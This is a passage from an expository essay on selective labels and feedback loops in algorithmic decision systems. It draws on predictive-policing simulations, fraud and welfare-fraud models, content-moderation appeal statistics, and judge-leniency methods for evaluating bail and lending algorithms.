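where k is the number of officers in the neighbourhood. One officer detects half of the crimes there, two detect three quarters, and a neighbourhood with no officers has no detections. Semsar and colleagues also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the crimes (all types or only aggravated assault), which made eight settings, and ran each one 20 times.

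Averaged over the 300 days, patrols guided by PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in six settings when patrols were measured relative to crime, and in five when patrols were measured alone. Critics of predictive policing had rarely asked whether the older method was fairer, and in this simulation it was usually less fair.

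PredPol's advantage shrank over time. Its patrols became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-history map. By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate in six settings. New discoveries change a long archive slowly, whereas PredPol responds to them quickly because it emphasises recent crimes. Semsar and colleagues expect that a longer simulation might reverse the ranking.

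The racial gap didn't always widen. In the settings where it narrowed, patrols were shifting towards the group that had fewer at the start. The gap could therefore close and then reopen with that group patrolled more, although the simulation ended too soon to show this. The urn model of Ensign and colleagues keeps crime rates fixed, but Baltimore's crime moved around during the year, and residents' reports could draw patrols to places where the algorithm had sent few.

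The direction of the drift depended on which crimes the algorithm used. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of patrols exceeds its share of crime. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods PredPol most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white. This is consistent with the mathematics of the loop, which has no term for race and directs patrols to whichever area produces more records. In Oakland, the drug records were concentrated in non-white neighbourhoods, so patrols went there.

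However, the Baltimore study treats the police department's records as a complete list of crimes. It also gives every neighbourhood the same 40 per cent reporting rate, which excludes the differences in reporting found in Bogotá. If residents of Black neighbourhoods report a smaller share of crimes, the finding about white neighbourhoods could change. The study also has no simulation in which the algorithms receive data on every crime, so it is hard to separate the effect of the feedback loop from ordinary seasonal changes in crime.

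### What the simulations can establish

| | Oakland | Bogotá | Baltimore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as true crime | Survey estimate of drug users | Artificial crimes based on a victim survey | Crimes in police records |
| Used for the forecast | Police records of drug crime | Crimes that victims report | Crimes that patrols detect, with or without reports |
| Do patrols add records? | Only in the second run, by 20 per cent | No | Yes, by a formula |

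A simulation can refute a general claim with one counterexample. PredPol's founders described the system as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The Oakland study shows that such inputs don't guarantee equal treatment, and this conclusion would hold even if the survey were somewhat inaccurate. The size of the effect in a real city is harder to estimate from a simulation, because it depends on how often patrols find crime and how often victims report it. The researchers had to assume at least one of these rates in each study.

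The assumptions also affect a dispute over whether the bias comes from the data or the model. Akpinar and colleagues blamed the data because two different methods made the same kind of error. According to Semsar and colleagues, Chapman and colleagues (2022) blamed the model. Chapman's team spread artificial crime evenly and at random, ran PredPol for 48 days with police in the ten highest-ranked regions, and saw hotspots form. When they removed the feedback, no hotspots appeared. Semsar and colleagues object that removing the feedback changed the data but not the model. They also suspect that hotspots would have formed under any ranking, because police could go to only ten regions. In their own simulation, the choice of algorithm and of crimes both changed the result.

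I think the dispute is partly about words.

In Bogotá, the records were wrong before anyone made a forecast. In Chapman and colleagues' test, they became wrong because police went only to the places picked using the forecast. A department may have both problems at once. Once a system retrains on its own discoveries, its model partly produces its data.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses arrests from the randomised trial of PredPol's algorithm, which ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map with 20 boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, and they didn't know which. Excluding days when the analyst was absent left 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days across the three divisions. Brantingham and Mohler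 had a commercial interest in the result, since they turned their research into the company PredPol during the trial.

The racial make-up of arrests was almost the same on both kinds of day. In Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66.4 per cent of those arrested on analyst days and 67.3 per cent on algorithm days. A test across the three divisions gave a p-value of 0.70, so chance alone would often produce differences this large.

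But only about 6 per cent of the arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so a substantial change there might not show up in the division totals. The figures below are for arrests inside the boxes. North Hollywood had more analyst days than algorithm days, so its algorithm figures are scaled up to match.

| Division | All arrests, analyst days | All arrests, algorithm days | Black people arrested, analyst days | Black people arrested, algorithm days |
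|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 2 | 9 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 9 | 15 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 71 | 158 |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues say this is because the algorithm picked places with more crime, and arrests per recorded crime were indeed level or lower. They again found no significant racial difference (p = 0.40). But the numbers are small. In Southwest's boxes, the Black share of arrests rose from 70 to 76 per cent, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

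Isaac reanalysed the same figures as arrests per 100,000 residents and concluded that the algorithm had significantly increased arrests of Black people. His test appears to treat those rates as counts of arrests, which makes small numbers look more certain than they are, especially in Foothill, where 3.4 per cent of residents are Black. With the arrest counts for Black people instead, his test statistic falls from 15.7 to about 1.3, which is not significant. His stronger objection is that the algorithm forecast only three kinds of property crime, but the trial counted arrests for every offence, including many for minor matters such as loitering or drug possession.

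The trial also can't test what happens when a system retrains on its own results for years. Because the maps alternated by day, both kinds of patrol fed the same crime records. If an algorithm day led to extra records in one area, those records could influence both the analyst's and the algorithm's maps the next day. Any resulting bias would affect both groups and largely cancel out of the comparison. To test this feedback loop, researchers would need to assign each district to one method for a long period and keep the districts' records separate.

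A second limit is the comparison group. The analysts used police data too, so a finding of no difference means that arrests guided by the algorithm were about as biased as those guided by the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, and they warn that the result may not apply to systems that forecast arrests or offences that police have more discretion over.

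### When patrols prevent crime

Patrols can also reduce the crimes used to train a forecast. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes behind its daytime predictions, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes without displaying them, so Jabri could compare boxes officers received before the change with similar boxes they would have received after it under the old settings.

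Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, as one would expect if officers find more offences where they patrol. The effects on arrests were worse for Black people than for white people, for both serious violent crime and traffic incidents. For violent crime, the disparity arose because arrests of white people fell.

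Patrols can therefore raise or lower the crime forecast for an area. If the forecast uses traffic offences, patrols create records that lead to more patrols. If it uses burglaries, patrols that deter burglars leave the area with fewer records, and the forecast then directs police elsewhere. The labels still depend on where police patrol, but in this case they make the area look safer than it would be without patrols.

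A field experiment in Pittsburgh limited the first kind of loop by focusing its forecasts on serious offences, which were chosen because reports of them depend less on whether police are present (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020). According to Akpinar and colleagues, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so the patrols can have added very little to the arrest records.

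### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, which is what the systems in Oakland, Bogotá, Baltimore and Los Angeles produced.

Predictive policing is still used in the United States, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) calls it one of the most debated and most often misunderstood policing strategies. Some newer programmes select people instead of places. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a 404 Media investigation, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers they do not suspect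 of any specific crime. If the units learned from what police found in those stops, they would have detection labels only for the drivers they had selected.

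## Fraud flags and moderation removals: evidence from deployed systems

Payment fraud leaves a fuller record than street crime, except for the payments a fraud system blocks. A bank usually learns of card fraud it missed because the cardholder has a reason to dispute the charge, while police may never learn of a crime that no patrol sees and no victim reports.

### The life of a fraud label

Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe the process from their experience at Booking.com. A model scores each payment, and the company combines the score with rules its fraud investigators wrote to decide whether to let the payment through, ask for more verification, block it or send it to an investigator.

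Investigators label payments within minutes or days, but they can review only a limited number and sometimes miss well-hidden fraud. If a fraudulent payment goes through unexamined, the company typically finds out days or weeks later, when the card issuer notifies it. Cardholders never dispute a blocked payment, because no money was taken. Tax and colleagues argue that the company can't treat a blocked payment as a labelled case, because the only evidence of fraud is the company's own suspicion.

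*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a real card-fraud system, only 1 per cent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 per cent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this delay the blind period. A company that retrains its model every night has to leave out its most recent payments or count recent, undetected frauds as genuine payments.

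Some systems use two models to deal with delayed labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which one model learns from alerts that investigators have just checked, and the other learns from the delayed labels. The risk score is a weighted combination of the two models' outputs. The first model can adapt quickly to new kinds of fraud, but it is trained only on payments that the system already found suspicious.

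### Retraining on the payments that got through

When the company retrains the model, it can leave out the blocked payments because it doesn't know their true labels. The new model then learns mostly from frauds the old one missed. In this invented example, the old model catches fraud well in gift-card purchases but poorly in hotel bookings.

| | Gift cards | Hotel bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
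| Fraudulent payments | 400 | 50 |
| Frauds blocked | 380 | 5 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 100 | 5 |
| Payments let through | 520 | 990 |
| Frauds among those let through | 20 | 45 |
| Fraud rate in the new training data | 3.8% | 4.5% |

Gift-card purchases have eight times as much fraud as hotel bookings, but they look slightly safer in the new training data. If the retrained model relaxes its checks on gift cards, the frauds go through and disputes arrive over the following weeks. The next round of training can then correct the mistake, but only after those frauds have succeeded. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them, so fraudsters may find such a gap quickly.

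### Recording blocked cases as fraud

The company can instead record every blocked case as fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) call this common practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. They tested the consequences on more than 500,000 online account applications at a large retail bank, about 1 per cent of which were fraudulent. Banks commonly limit the *false-positive rate*, the share of legitimate applicants whom the model flags, and the limit in this test was 5 per cent.

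The experiment moved through the data a month at a time, training a new model in each of four rounds. The fraud examples for later models included frauds that earlier models had missed, which eventually come to light, and everyone the earlier models had flagged, even legitimate applicants.

Such errors can build up quickly. Out of 10,000 applications, 100 are fraudulent. The first model catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 legitimate ones, or 495. The bank now has 595 fraud labels, and five in six are false. It sets the next cut-off to flag 5 per cent of the applicants it believes are legitimate, but that group no longer includes the 495 most suspicious-looking ones. If the new model flags the same kinds of applicant as the old one plus 5 per cent of the remaining 9,405, its true false-positive rate is nearly 10 per cent. After two more rounds the rate is about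 19 per cent, although the bank's own test still shows 5 per cent each time.

The increase in the experiment was larger among older applicants, whose true false-positive rate rose from 8 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent in the last. The gap between older and younger applicants also widened, which a bank relying on its own labels would not have detected. Pombal and colleagues then tried a common fairness correction, setting a separate cut-off for each group to equalise their false-positive rates. The gap still tended to widen, because the correction equalised rates calculated from labels that were already wrong. Discarding older training data brought the bank's estimate closer to the true rate but increased the gap between the groups.

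This was a replay of past applications, so it doesn't show how fast a working bank's errors would grow. It also assumes the bank blocks everyone the model flags, whereas many companies first ask for more verification or have an investigator look at the case. But it shows why this mistake is harder to discover than the one in the gift-card example. A fraud that gets through leads to a dispute, while a legitimate applicant the bank turns away leaves nothing in the data to contradict the label.

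### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Welfare offices have no equivalent of a cardholder disputing a charge, so if nobody investigates a recipient, the office may never learn whether that person broke the rules.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and referred about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients for investigation each year. The city gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports the model, its code and a file of charts summarising the training data, and accidentally included the training data itself in the file's source code. The journalists published their analysis in 2023. The model learned from records of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included unintentional violations.

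The city told the journalists that it had selected people at random, through investigations on a particular theme, and with the model. It added the results from all three to the training data and retrained the model every year, which created a feedback loop. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of those the city picked at random. Age was the most important variable in the model, and younger people received higher scores. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

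Combining cases from different kinds of investigation can also create patterns that don't exist among recipients. Lighthouse Reports found that some cases came from anonymous tips, which it said might uncover fraud more often than themed investigations. In an invented example, 60 per cent of tips and 20 per cent of themed investigations find a violation, for men and women alike. If 80 per cent of the women in the data came from tips and 80 per cent of the men from themed investigations, 52 per cent of the women would have a fraud label and only 28 per cent of the men. A model trained on this data would rate women as riskier, even though the only difference is in how the city chose people to investigate.

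The journalists tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time in copies of the training data. When they gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they gave everyone good Dutch. It flagged 1.25 times as many when everyone was a woman as when everyone was a man. These tests show that the model used language and sex. The journalists couldn't tell whether its predictions were less accurate for one group, because they didn't have the fraud labels, which the city had withheld, and didn't know which people it had picked at random. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. The city suspended it in 2021 after finding bias it could not remove.

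Amsterdam tried harder to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications on 15 features, none of which directly recorded sex or ethnicity. The model learned from past investigations which applications were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. In Lighthouse Reports' 2025 analysis, more than half the training cases had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the population.

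That difference affects what a score means. The model flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. If 7 per cent of applications needed investigating, and both those that did and those that didn't otherwise looked like their counterparts in the training data, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cut-off was probably too low.

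In a first test, investigators re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city reduced this gap by reweighting the training cases. Among cases that merited investigation, for example, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. The city chose these weights to balance errors between groups, whereas the inverse propensity weighting described earlier bases them on each person's chance of having been investigated.

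Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that its Smart Check model could pick out applications better than a staff member and treated most groups more equally. When the model screened real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the model that November. Smart Check had not been retrained on its own flags, so a feedback loop can't explain the failure. Caseworkers had selected the cases it was trained on and labelled them subjectively.

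### When a removal becomes a training example

In content moderation, a removed post counts as a violation unless a reviewer or an appeal overturns the removal, because there is no later event to check the label against, as there is with a disputed charge in fraud detection.

Two recent systems show how these decisions become training data. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a platform where an AI model labels videos. The platform automatically accepts labels with very high or very low scores, and human annotators handle the rest. The labels train separate models that help decide which videos to remove or show to fewer people. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of earlier cases and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases,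 but later additions come from the system's own moderation logs.

Annotators review a sample of the automatic video labels in one system, and moderators audit a sample of the logged cases in the other. The video platform also feeds labels corrected on appeal back into training. But appeals by creators correct only removals of harmless videos, because creators have no reason to ask the platform to remove their own harmful videos that it missed.

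Corrections can also arrive late. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 206,724 labels that the social network Bluesky had placed on posts and later reversed. The median time from a post's creation to the reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels, 3.4 days for sexual content and about a month and a half for spam. A classifier retrained every week would have learned from many of the mistaken spam labels before Bluesky reversed them.

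### What appeals reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, so platforms now publish figures on appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. People are more likely to appeal when they think they can win, so this figure can't be used as the error rate for all decisions. Some users who didn't appeal may also not have broken any rule.

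The rates also vary greatly between platforms. Maynard compiled their reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. TikTok reversed 46.2 per cent of the complaints it decided, Snapchat 11.8 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives more hopeless appeals or judges appeals more strictly. It issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same period.

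The appeals process alone can change such a rate substantially. *AppealMod* (Atreja, 2023) reports a field experiment with a system that asked users for more information before volunteer moderators saw their appeals. Many users dropped out, so moderators saw only 30 per cent of the initial appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in the control group. The share of reviewed appeals that succeeded must therefore have been about three times as high, even though the original decisions were wrong just as often.

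Platforms can also choose how to turn appeals into a measure of accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) for September defined accuracy as the proportion of appealed videos and ads that TikTok did not reinstate, and gave a figure of about 94 per cent for its automated moderation. The next report, for October to December, used the proportion of decisions "upheld or maintained" and gave 98.6 per cent. The new wording appears to count unappealed removals as correct. If users appeal 10 of 100 removals and win 4, accuracy is 60 per cent among the appeals and 96 per cent among all removals, but neither figure measures how many of the other 90 were mistakes.

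Meta has reviewers relabel a sample of the content it has acted on, so its estimate of how often it is right doesn't depend on who appeals (*Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision, the share of these actions that were correct, as about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. Roughly one action in eleven or twelve was therefore wrong by Meta's own standards. If a classifier were trained on these removals without correction, about the same share of its examples of violations would be mislabelled. The sample covers only content that Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure the violations Meta missed.

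### Limits on errors from appeals and reports

Appeals can still prove that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, who work at Meta, begin with the fact that each successful appeal identifies a removal that the platform itself now considers wrong. If D is the number of removals and R the number reversed, then at least R/D of the removals were wrong, whoever chose to appeal. If up to a share ε of the reversals happened for other reasons, such as new evidence or goodwill, the minimum becomes

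(1 − ε)R/D

In their invented example, a platform removes a million items, reverses 47,000 of those decisions and has a limit of 3 per cent wrongful removals. The reversals come to 4.7 per cent of removals, so the platform has exceeded its limit unless more than 36 per cent of the reversed removals had been correct. The wrongful removals found through appeals give a minimum for the error rate, which further appeals could raise but a lack of appeals can't lower.

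ITWeb reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and later reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8 per cent. This is a rough minimum for the share of removals that were wrong, but only if the reinstated videos were among those removals and TikTok restored them because it had made a mistake. If some had been removed in an earlier quarter, 4.8 per cent could overstate the error rate.

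The method can reveal a problem but can't show that a system works well. A platform could reduce R simply by granting fewer appeals. The original decision and the appeal may also rest on the same misreading of the rules, in which case neither will reveal the error.

User reports put a similar limit on *recall*, the share of all violations that the platform removes. If reports lead it to confirm C violations that it had wrongly left up, and it correctly removed T others, recall is at most

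T/(T + C)

With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall can't be higher than 87.7 per cent, even if every removal was correct. But if the platform had missed a million violations in total, recall would be at most 50 per cent, and its records of removals, appeals and confirmed reports could be exactly the same.

Narrowing that range requires labelling content that the system left alone. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) looked for possible misses on Bluesky by collecting unflagged posts similar in meaning to posts the network had already moderated. This method can reveal inconsistent enforcement, but it is unlikely to find violations unlike any in the moderation record. A random sample can include those too, although its labels still depend on the reviewers. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual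 activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

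## Quasi-random assignment of decision-makers

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. But another judge in the same courthouse might have released them. If a duty roster determines who hears each case, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient judges' releases reveal outcomes for some of the kinds of people whom stricter judges jail. This helps even when judges act on things missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct for those missing factors.

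In an invented example, Judges A and B each hear 100 defendants. A releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. B releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The two groups of defendants differed only by chance, so B's ten extra jailings prevented four failures to appear. If B jails everyone A would jail plus ten others, those ten had a 40 per cent risk of failing to appear if released. B's own records contain no outcomes for them because B jailed them.

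### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called *contraction*, which uses such differences between judges to compare an algorithm with a human decision-maker. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because that judge has the fewest missing outcomes. The algorithm ranks these people by predicted risk and marks the riskiest for jail until the release rate equals that of a stricter judge. To match Judge B, it must mark ten of the 90 people Judge A released. If six of those ten had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80.

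| | Judge A | Judge B | A's releases after the algorithm jails ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Failed to appear | 18 | 14 | 12 |

The comparison is between 12 and 14 failures to appear, each out of 100 defendants. The release rates have to be equal because jailing more people reduces failures to appear even if the judge chooses whom to jail at random. Every failure in the table was recorded, so we don't need to guess what jailed defendants would have done. The algorithm may have learned only from released defendants, which could make its ranking worse, but contraction would then show a smaller gain.

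The last column describes the combined choices of A and the algorithm, since A chose the first ten people to jail and the algorithm chose only the next ten. For the same reason, contraction can't test an algorithm that would release people whom A jailed.

### Whom stricter judges jail

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases required a decision about release before trial. They trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that bail judges are supposed to consider under state law. The paper calls this outcome "crime" in the New York data. The judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those failed to appear.

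The algorithm gave the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants a 62.6 per cent chance of failing to appear. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it but thought that only an even higher risk justified jail.

Differences between judges help to decide between these explanations. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, a judge's leniency appeared unrelated to the defendants' recorded characteristics. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the judges in the second fifth had only used a lower cut-off on the algorithm's ranking, the extra defendants they jailed would all have been among the riskiest 12 per cent. Only 33.2 per cent of them were, and the others were spread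 throughout the rest of the ranking.

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to compare judges' jailing decisions with an algorithm's. On average, the four stricter groups of judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 18.7 per cent fewer failures to appear. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate 6.3 points instead of 13. If it had chosen whom to jail for the full 13-point increase, it could have cut failures to appear by 32.9 per cent.

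### What depends on imputed outcomes

The paper's best-known results come from a different simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. If it releases the same share of defendants as the judges did, failures to appear fall by 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, it could jail 41.8 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

An algorithm that decides every case would release some people whom the judges jailed, and quasi-random assignment alone doesn't show what their outcomes would have been. Kleinberg and colleagues *imputed* these outcomes by giving each jailed defendant the outcome of released defendants with similar records. Like inverse propensity weighting, this would understate the jailed defendants' risk if judges had jailed them because of warning signs missing from the data, such as the gang tattoos in the paper's example.

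Two checks suggest that the gain would survive a good deal of such error. Most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. The paper also recalculates the gain under the worst-case assumption that everyone jailed by even the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, 58.3 per cent of the reduction in failures to appear and 44.2 per cent of the reduction in jailing remain.

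| What the algorithm decides | Estimated effect | Outcomes used |
|---|---|---|
| Whom stricter judges jail beyond the most lenient judges' jailings | Failures to appear fall by 32.9 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent under the judges | Recorded |
| Every case, at the judges' release rate | Failures fall by 24.7 per cent | Recorded and imputed |
| The same, on the worst assumption | Failures fall by about 14 per cent | Recorded, imputed and assumed |

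The estimates also assume that judges would follow the algorithm, and no record of past decisions can test that.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate in that judge's cases would be an unbiased estimate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but researchers can estimate that rate by extrapolating from judges who release most defendants. Suppose judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants find misconduct among 24, 27 and 30 per cent of those they release. A straight line through these points reaches 33 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent.

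The estimate depends on the line staying straight at release rates that no judge has. Of every 100 defendants seen by the judge who releases 90 per cent, 27 commit misconduct after release, and ten are detained, so their outcomes are unknown. If all 100 were released, the misconduct rate could therefore be anything from 27 to 37 per cent. An estimate of 33 per cent implies that six of the ten detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

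*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this method to 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, counting both failures to appear and new arrests as misconduct. The estimated misconduct rates were 34.6 per cent for all white defendants and 43.6 per cent for all Black defendants. Among defendants whom judges released, the rates were 27 and 34 per cent (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*).

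The 2024 paper, whose final version appeared in 2025, uses the same extrapolation to build a corrected predictor. A linear regression can be calculated from a small set of averages, without knowing the outcome of every case. These include the overall misconduct rate and, for each input, an average such as the share of all defendants who have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. For each judge, the researchers calculated these averages among the people that judge released. They then extended the line for each average to a release rate of 100 per cent and put the results into the regression formula. The resulting regression describes all defendants, including those who were jailed.

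Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the average squared error by about 12.5 per cent compared with a regression trained on released defendants. But the researchers calculated that error from the same extrapolated averages, and the corrected regression was the one that minimised it, so some improvement was guaranteed. The size of the improvement is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

The correction barely changed the racial gap in risk scores. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. To remove this gap, Arnold and colleagues subtracted from each input the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The resulting predictor still had 12.1 per cent less error than the conventional one. However, the adjustment uses each defendant's race explicitly,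 and Arnold and colleagues say its legal status is unclear.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts already give judges a risk score and let them overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether this helps in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among those released with the rate expected if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Some of that second group were in jail, so the researchers estimated its rate by extrapolating across judges, as in New York.

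Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, and in a survey they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The unrecorded information that judges use can therefore be valuable, but most judges in this city did not use it well.

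### When an algorithm would accept people whom humans refused

Some evaluations avoid both imputation and extrapolation by calculating a range that must contain the answer. D'Amour explains the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and an algorithm would accept 60 of those 300. If all 60 would default, accepting them adds 60 mistakes to the algorithm's total. If all 60 would repay, refusing them added 60 to the officers' total. The difference between the two totals could therefore vary by 120, or 12 per cent of applicants.

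The general formula for the width of the range is

(1 + c) × the share of cases that the human refused and the algorithm would accept

where c is the cost of wrongly refusing someone divided by the cost of wrongly accepting someone. In the example, c is 1. If the algorithm would only refuse more people than the officers do, the width is zero and the comparison is exact. This is why contraction needs no imputed outcomes.

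A trial that compares two ways of making the human decisions can narrow the range. Suppose the algorithm would accept 500 of 1,000 applicants. A strict group of officers lends to 400 of the 500, of whom 380 repay and 20 default. A more permissive group, facing similar applicants, lends to 440, of whom 370 repay and 70 default. The permissive group's results alone leave 60 outcomes unknown. But the strict group's results show that at least 380 of the 500 would repay, and the permissive group's show that at least 70 would default. No applicant can both repay and default, so only 50 outcomes remain unknown. D'Amour notes that this range is tighter than the one from the earlier practice of comparing the algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker.

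### Training a model on several people's decisions

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses similar ranges to train a model. Among defendants with the same recorded features, the lower limit on the failure rate is the share of a judge's defendants who were released and failed to appear. Adding the share whom the judge jailed gives the upper limit. Judge A's limits are 18 and 28 per cent, and Judge B's are 14 and 34. Because both judges see the same kind of people, the true rate must lie within both ranges. B's range contains A's, so it doesn't narrow the estimate, but a Judge C who releases 85 of 100 defendants, of whom 21 fail to appear, would raise the lower limit to 21 per cent. The training method looks for the classifier with the smallest worst-case error that these ranges allow.

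Chen and colleagues also give a formula for an exact failure rate. With two judges, it divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. For A and B, this gives 4/10, or 40 per cent. The formula is correct only if the people on whom the judges disagree are as risky, on average, as everyone else with the same recorded features. If all of A's and B's defendants had the same recorded features, this assumption would be false, because A's cases alone show that the rate is at most 28 per cent.

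The researchers tested both methods on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, some of whose decisions depended on information hidden from the model, and removed the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. Inverse propensity weighting did about as well as ignoring the problem. The new methods' advantage over those baselines, especially that of the method using ranges, grew as the hidden information influenced the officers more. The method using ranges did better than the exact method even when the exact formula's assumption held, perhaps because the exact method divides by an estimate that can be unstable.

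### Judges who differ in skill

Economists have long used the random assignment of judges, doctors and patent examiners to estimate the effects of their decisions. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains that the usual method relies on *monotonicity*, which means that if one judge would release a defendant whom another would jail, the first judge must be at least as lenient in every other case. Equivalently, all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release.

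Differences in skill can break this rule. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants would fail to appear if released. A careful judge wrongly releases 10 per cent of those 30 and wrongly detains 10 per cent of the other 70, while a careless judge makes each error 30 per cent of the time. The careful judge releases 66 people, of whom 3 fail to appear. The careless judge releases 58, of whom 9 fail to appear. The careless judge is stricter overall but releases three times as many people who fail to appear. The two-judge calculation from the start of this section would then give an impossible failure rate of −6/8, or minus 75 per cent, for the people on whom the judges disagree.

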